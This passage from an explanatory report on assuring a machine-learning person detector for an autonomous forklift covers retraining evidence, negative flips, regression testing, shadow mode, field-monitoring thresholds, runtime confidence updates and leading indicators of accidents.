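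They avoid this with a stronger belief, that the change did no harm however safe the old system really was. Before any new tests, even unlimited old evidence then guarantees no more confidence than the assessor has in the change itself. Suppose the forklift's developers retrain the network for the original site, where the limit is 0.005, and hold this belief with 90% confidence. If they assume a good network misses at most one person in 1,000, they need 187 new clean encounters for 95% confidence, as in the earlier calculation. If they hold the belief with only 70% confidence, they need 523, only 75 fewer than with no old evidence.

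The 90% confidence is easiest to defend when engineers add an independent monitor and change nothing else, because the new system then fails only where the old one did. Retraining can change the output for any image, so after retraining the developers would have to base their confidence on something like the supplier's record of past updates, and a record of ten updates is weak evidence for 90% confidence.

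*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) warns that even certainty that the new network is better doesn't justify using the old network's reliability as a starting point. Suppose the old network was equally likely to miss 0.001 or 0.02 of people. After 200 clean encounters, an engineer who started from these odds for the new network would be 98% confident that it meets the limit of 0.005. But retraining might have improved a bad network only from 0.02 to 0.006. The network would then still exceed the limit but be harder to expose by testing, so the justified confidence would be only 73%.

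### Better on average, worse for someone

A *negative flip* is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, measured how common these are in image classification. They trained one network on half the categories of a standard image collection, then a larger network on all of them. On the original categories, the error rate fell from 25.55% to 22.32%. However, 6.14% of the test images went from right to wrong, and the average improved only because more went from wrong to right. Their training method, which protects what the old model had learned, reduced the flips to 3.49% at best. Adding categories makes flips more likely, so a person detector retrained on more images of people might have fewer, but there is no reason to expect none.

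For the forklift, a few flips in the wrong place are enough. Suppose one in five people on the floor can't get out of the way, which puts the forklift just within its limit at the original site. Developers retrain the network with many new images of partly hidden people:

| | Old network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Misses, upright | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Misses, partly hidden | 0.01 | 0.001 |
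| Misses, lying down | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Misses, all people | 0.00299 | 0.00268 |
| Strikes per million hours | 0.998 | 1.036 |

The average miss probability falls by a tenth, and the forklift goes over its limit.

Regression testing means running the new version on cases that the old one handled. If engineers do this separately for each situation, they can catch a large deterioration that the average hides. Small deteriorations are hard to distinguish from chance. Suppose engineers replay 100 recordings of people lying down, and the new network misses eight people whom the old one detected but detects three whom the old one missed. If the two networks were equally good, a result at least this unfavourable to the new one would still occur about 11% of the time.

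As with other tests, the recordings leave out situations nobody thought of, and repeated retraining can tune the network to those recordings. There is also no reliable shortcut for finding the cases that the old network got right and the new one gets wrong. For language models, *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) concludes that no single signal predicts in general which correct answers an update will make wrong.

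*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends weighing the risk of an update against the risk of keeping the current version, which may be greater if that version has a critical flaw. With either choice, the evidence has to be labelled with the version it applies to. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) calls for timestamps and automatic traceability to earlier versions.

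### Shadow mode and unlabelled failures

Developers can try a new network on real traffic without letting it control the vehicle. In this *shadow mode*, the vehicle feeds the same images to both networks but acts only on the old one's output. The forklift fleet has about 550 encounters with people a day at the original site, so it would reach 5,990 encounters in eleven days. Reviewers can start with the far smaller number of encounters on which the networks disagree.

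But two networks trained on mostly the same images will often miss the same person, so reviewers also need a random sample of the cases where the networks agree. Shadow mode also can't show what would have happened with the new network in control. If the old network slows the vehicle, the new one has more time to detect a worker than it would have had at full speed. A trial at reduced speed, with the new network in control, is a sensible next step.

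Nobody labels the images in service, so someone has to define what counts as a failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe a procedure for a monitor that can interrupt a self-driving vehicle's plan:

1. Log every decision (not every camera frame), with the software version, the inputs and the conditions.
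2. If the monitor did nothing, judge its decision by what happened afterwards.
3. If it intervened, reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, because a safe outcome after braking doesn't prove that braking was necessary.
4. Count false alarms and misses separately.

They find that a log that records failures but not their type can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when assessors try to use it cautiously. Their analysis assumes that the judgements in steps 2 and 3 are right, which is hard to ensure in a reconstruction.

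Scanner stops provide a convenient substitute for labels on the forklift. Whenever a scanner stops the vehicle and the network has detected nobody, a reviewer can watch the clip to see whether there was a person. This review cannot find people whom the network and all the scanners miss.

### Thresholds for restriction and withdrawal

EASA asks applicants to define metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods in advance, and to collect data on near misses as well as accidents. TR 5469, in the text adopted by the Bureau of Indian Standards, suggests monitoring in the field and intervening when the assumptions behind the safety case no longer hold.

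The choice of threshold trades false alarms against late ones. At the original site, the fleet encounters about 4,000 people a week. The network is expected to miss about 12 of them, and a network at its limit would miss about 20.

| Alert at | Weeks with a false alarm | Chance of noticing, in one week, a network at its limit |
|---|---|---|
| 17 misses | 10% | 78% |
| 20 misses | 2% | 53% |

If an alert only means a lower speed while someone reviews the clips, 17 seems the better threshold, although it would cause about five weeks of reduced speed a year. Withdrawal needs a higher threshold, such as 30, which this network would almost never reach by chance. Contact with a person should stop the fleet immediately, whatever the weekly count. The operator should also set a threshold for the demand rate, which would have exposed the problem at the busier site on the first day.

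### Updating confidence at run time

Monitors usually report only whether a limit has been broken, as Herd and colleagues point out, and leave open how much this should weaken the safety argument. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, propose a rule for that. They attach three numbers to a claim: belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which always add up to 1. With r successes and s failures:

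belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

The remainder is uncertainty, the same quantity as in CUBICS. During operation, a monitor checks a *safety performance indicator*, a measurement with a threshold tied to a particular claim. Each new batch of results updates confidence in the claim in two steps. The first adds the new evidence to the old, which reduces uncertainty, so confidence grows slowly while there are no violations. The second moves some belief to disbelief in proportion to the evidence of violations, so confidence drops as soon as they occur.

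Herd, Heinemann and colleagues studied a network that detects traffic cones at motorway construction sites, in a driving simulator. Before deployment it had detected 2,334 cones and missed 106, a recall of 95.66%. These counts give a belief of 0.9558, a disbelief of 0.0434 and an uncertainty of 0.0008. The researchers then raised the uncertainty to allow for doubts about the test data. A monitor counted a frame as a violation if the network missed at least half the cones within a set distance, and it updated the claim after every ten frames.

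In a scene where cones probably hid one another, belief fell and then recovered slowly, ending lower than it began but with less uncertainty. A drive without violations strengthened belief. A short night drive produced too little evidence to remove all uncertainty.

The rule works as intended, but a few simulated scenes can't show whether the confidence it calculates matches the real risk. The monitor got the position of every cone from the simulator, and a real vehicle has no such source. The method also treats successive batches as independent, which they rarely are. A more practical problem is that the monitor counts a frame with no cones in range as a success. If the forklift's monitor did the same, a night of driving through empty aisles would raise confidence that the network detects people, so it should count encounters with people instead.

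The resulting belief is better suited to triggering action, because the deliberate penalty means engineers can't use it as a probability in the risk equation. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues suggest escalating when disbelief passes a threshold, and acting only on drops in belief that persist so that the system doesn't swing back and forth. For the forklift, a persistent drop could prompt more data collection or retraining, while a serious violation would still need an immediate response.

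### Warning before the first accident

The most serious events are the rarest, so accident records give the latest warning about the highest risks. For a fleet that runs 100,000 hours a year with both scanners fitted, the expected yearly numbers are:

| Event | Original site | Busier site |
|---|---|---|
| Someone enters the path | 200,000 | 2,000,000 |
| The network misses them | 600 | 6,000 |
| The scanners then fail too | 0.6 | 6 |
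| The forklift hits them | 0.06 | 0.6 |

At the busier site, the fleet's accident rate is six times the tolerable rate, but the fleet still has a 55% chance of getting through its first year there without hitting anyone, so a manager who waited for accidents would probably conclude that the move had gone well.

The usual reply is to watch *precursors*, events that precede accidents and happen much more often. Safety engineers call these leading indicators and accident counts lagging indicators. At the busier site, the fleet would log about 16 missed people a day and, about every two months, a near miss in which the scanners also fail. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues would keep leading and lagging indicators in separate claims so that the same evidence doesn't count twice.

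Precursors give early warning only of the kinds of accident they precede. Someone who has collapsed where neither the camera nor the scanners can detect them triggers no scanner stop and can't jump aside, so the first event logged may be the collision. Workers' reports and random video checks are the best chance of finding such a gap beforehand. A fall in scanner stops is also ambiguous, because it might mean that the network has improved or that dust has covered the scanners. The operator can tell which only by regularly driving the forklift at a test dummy with the network switched off.
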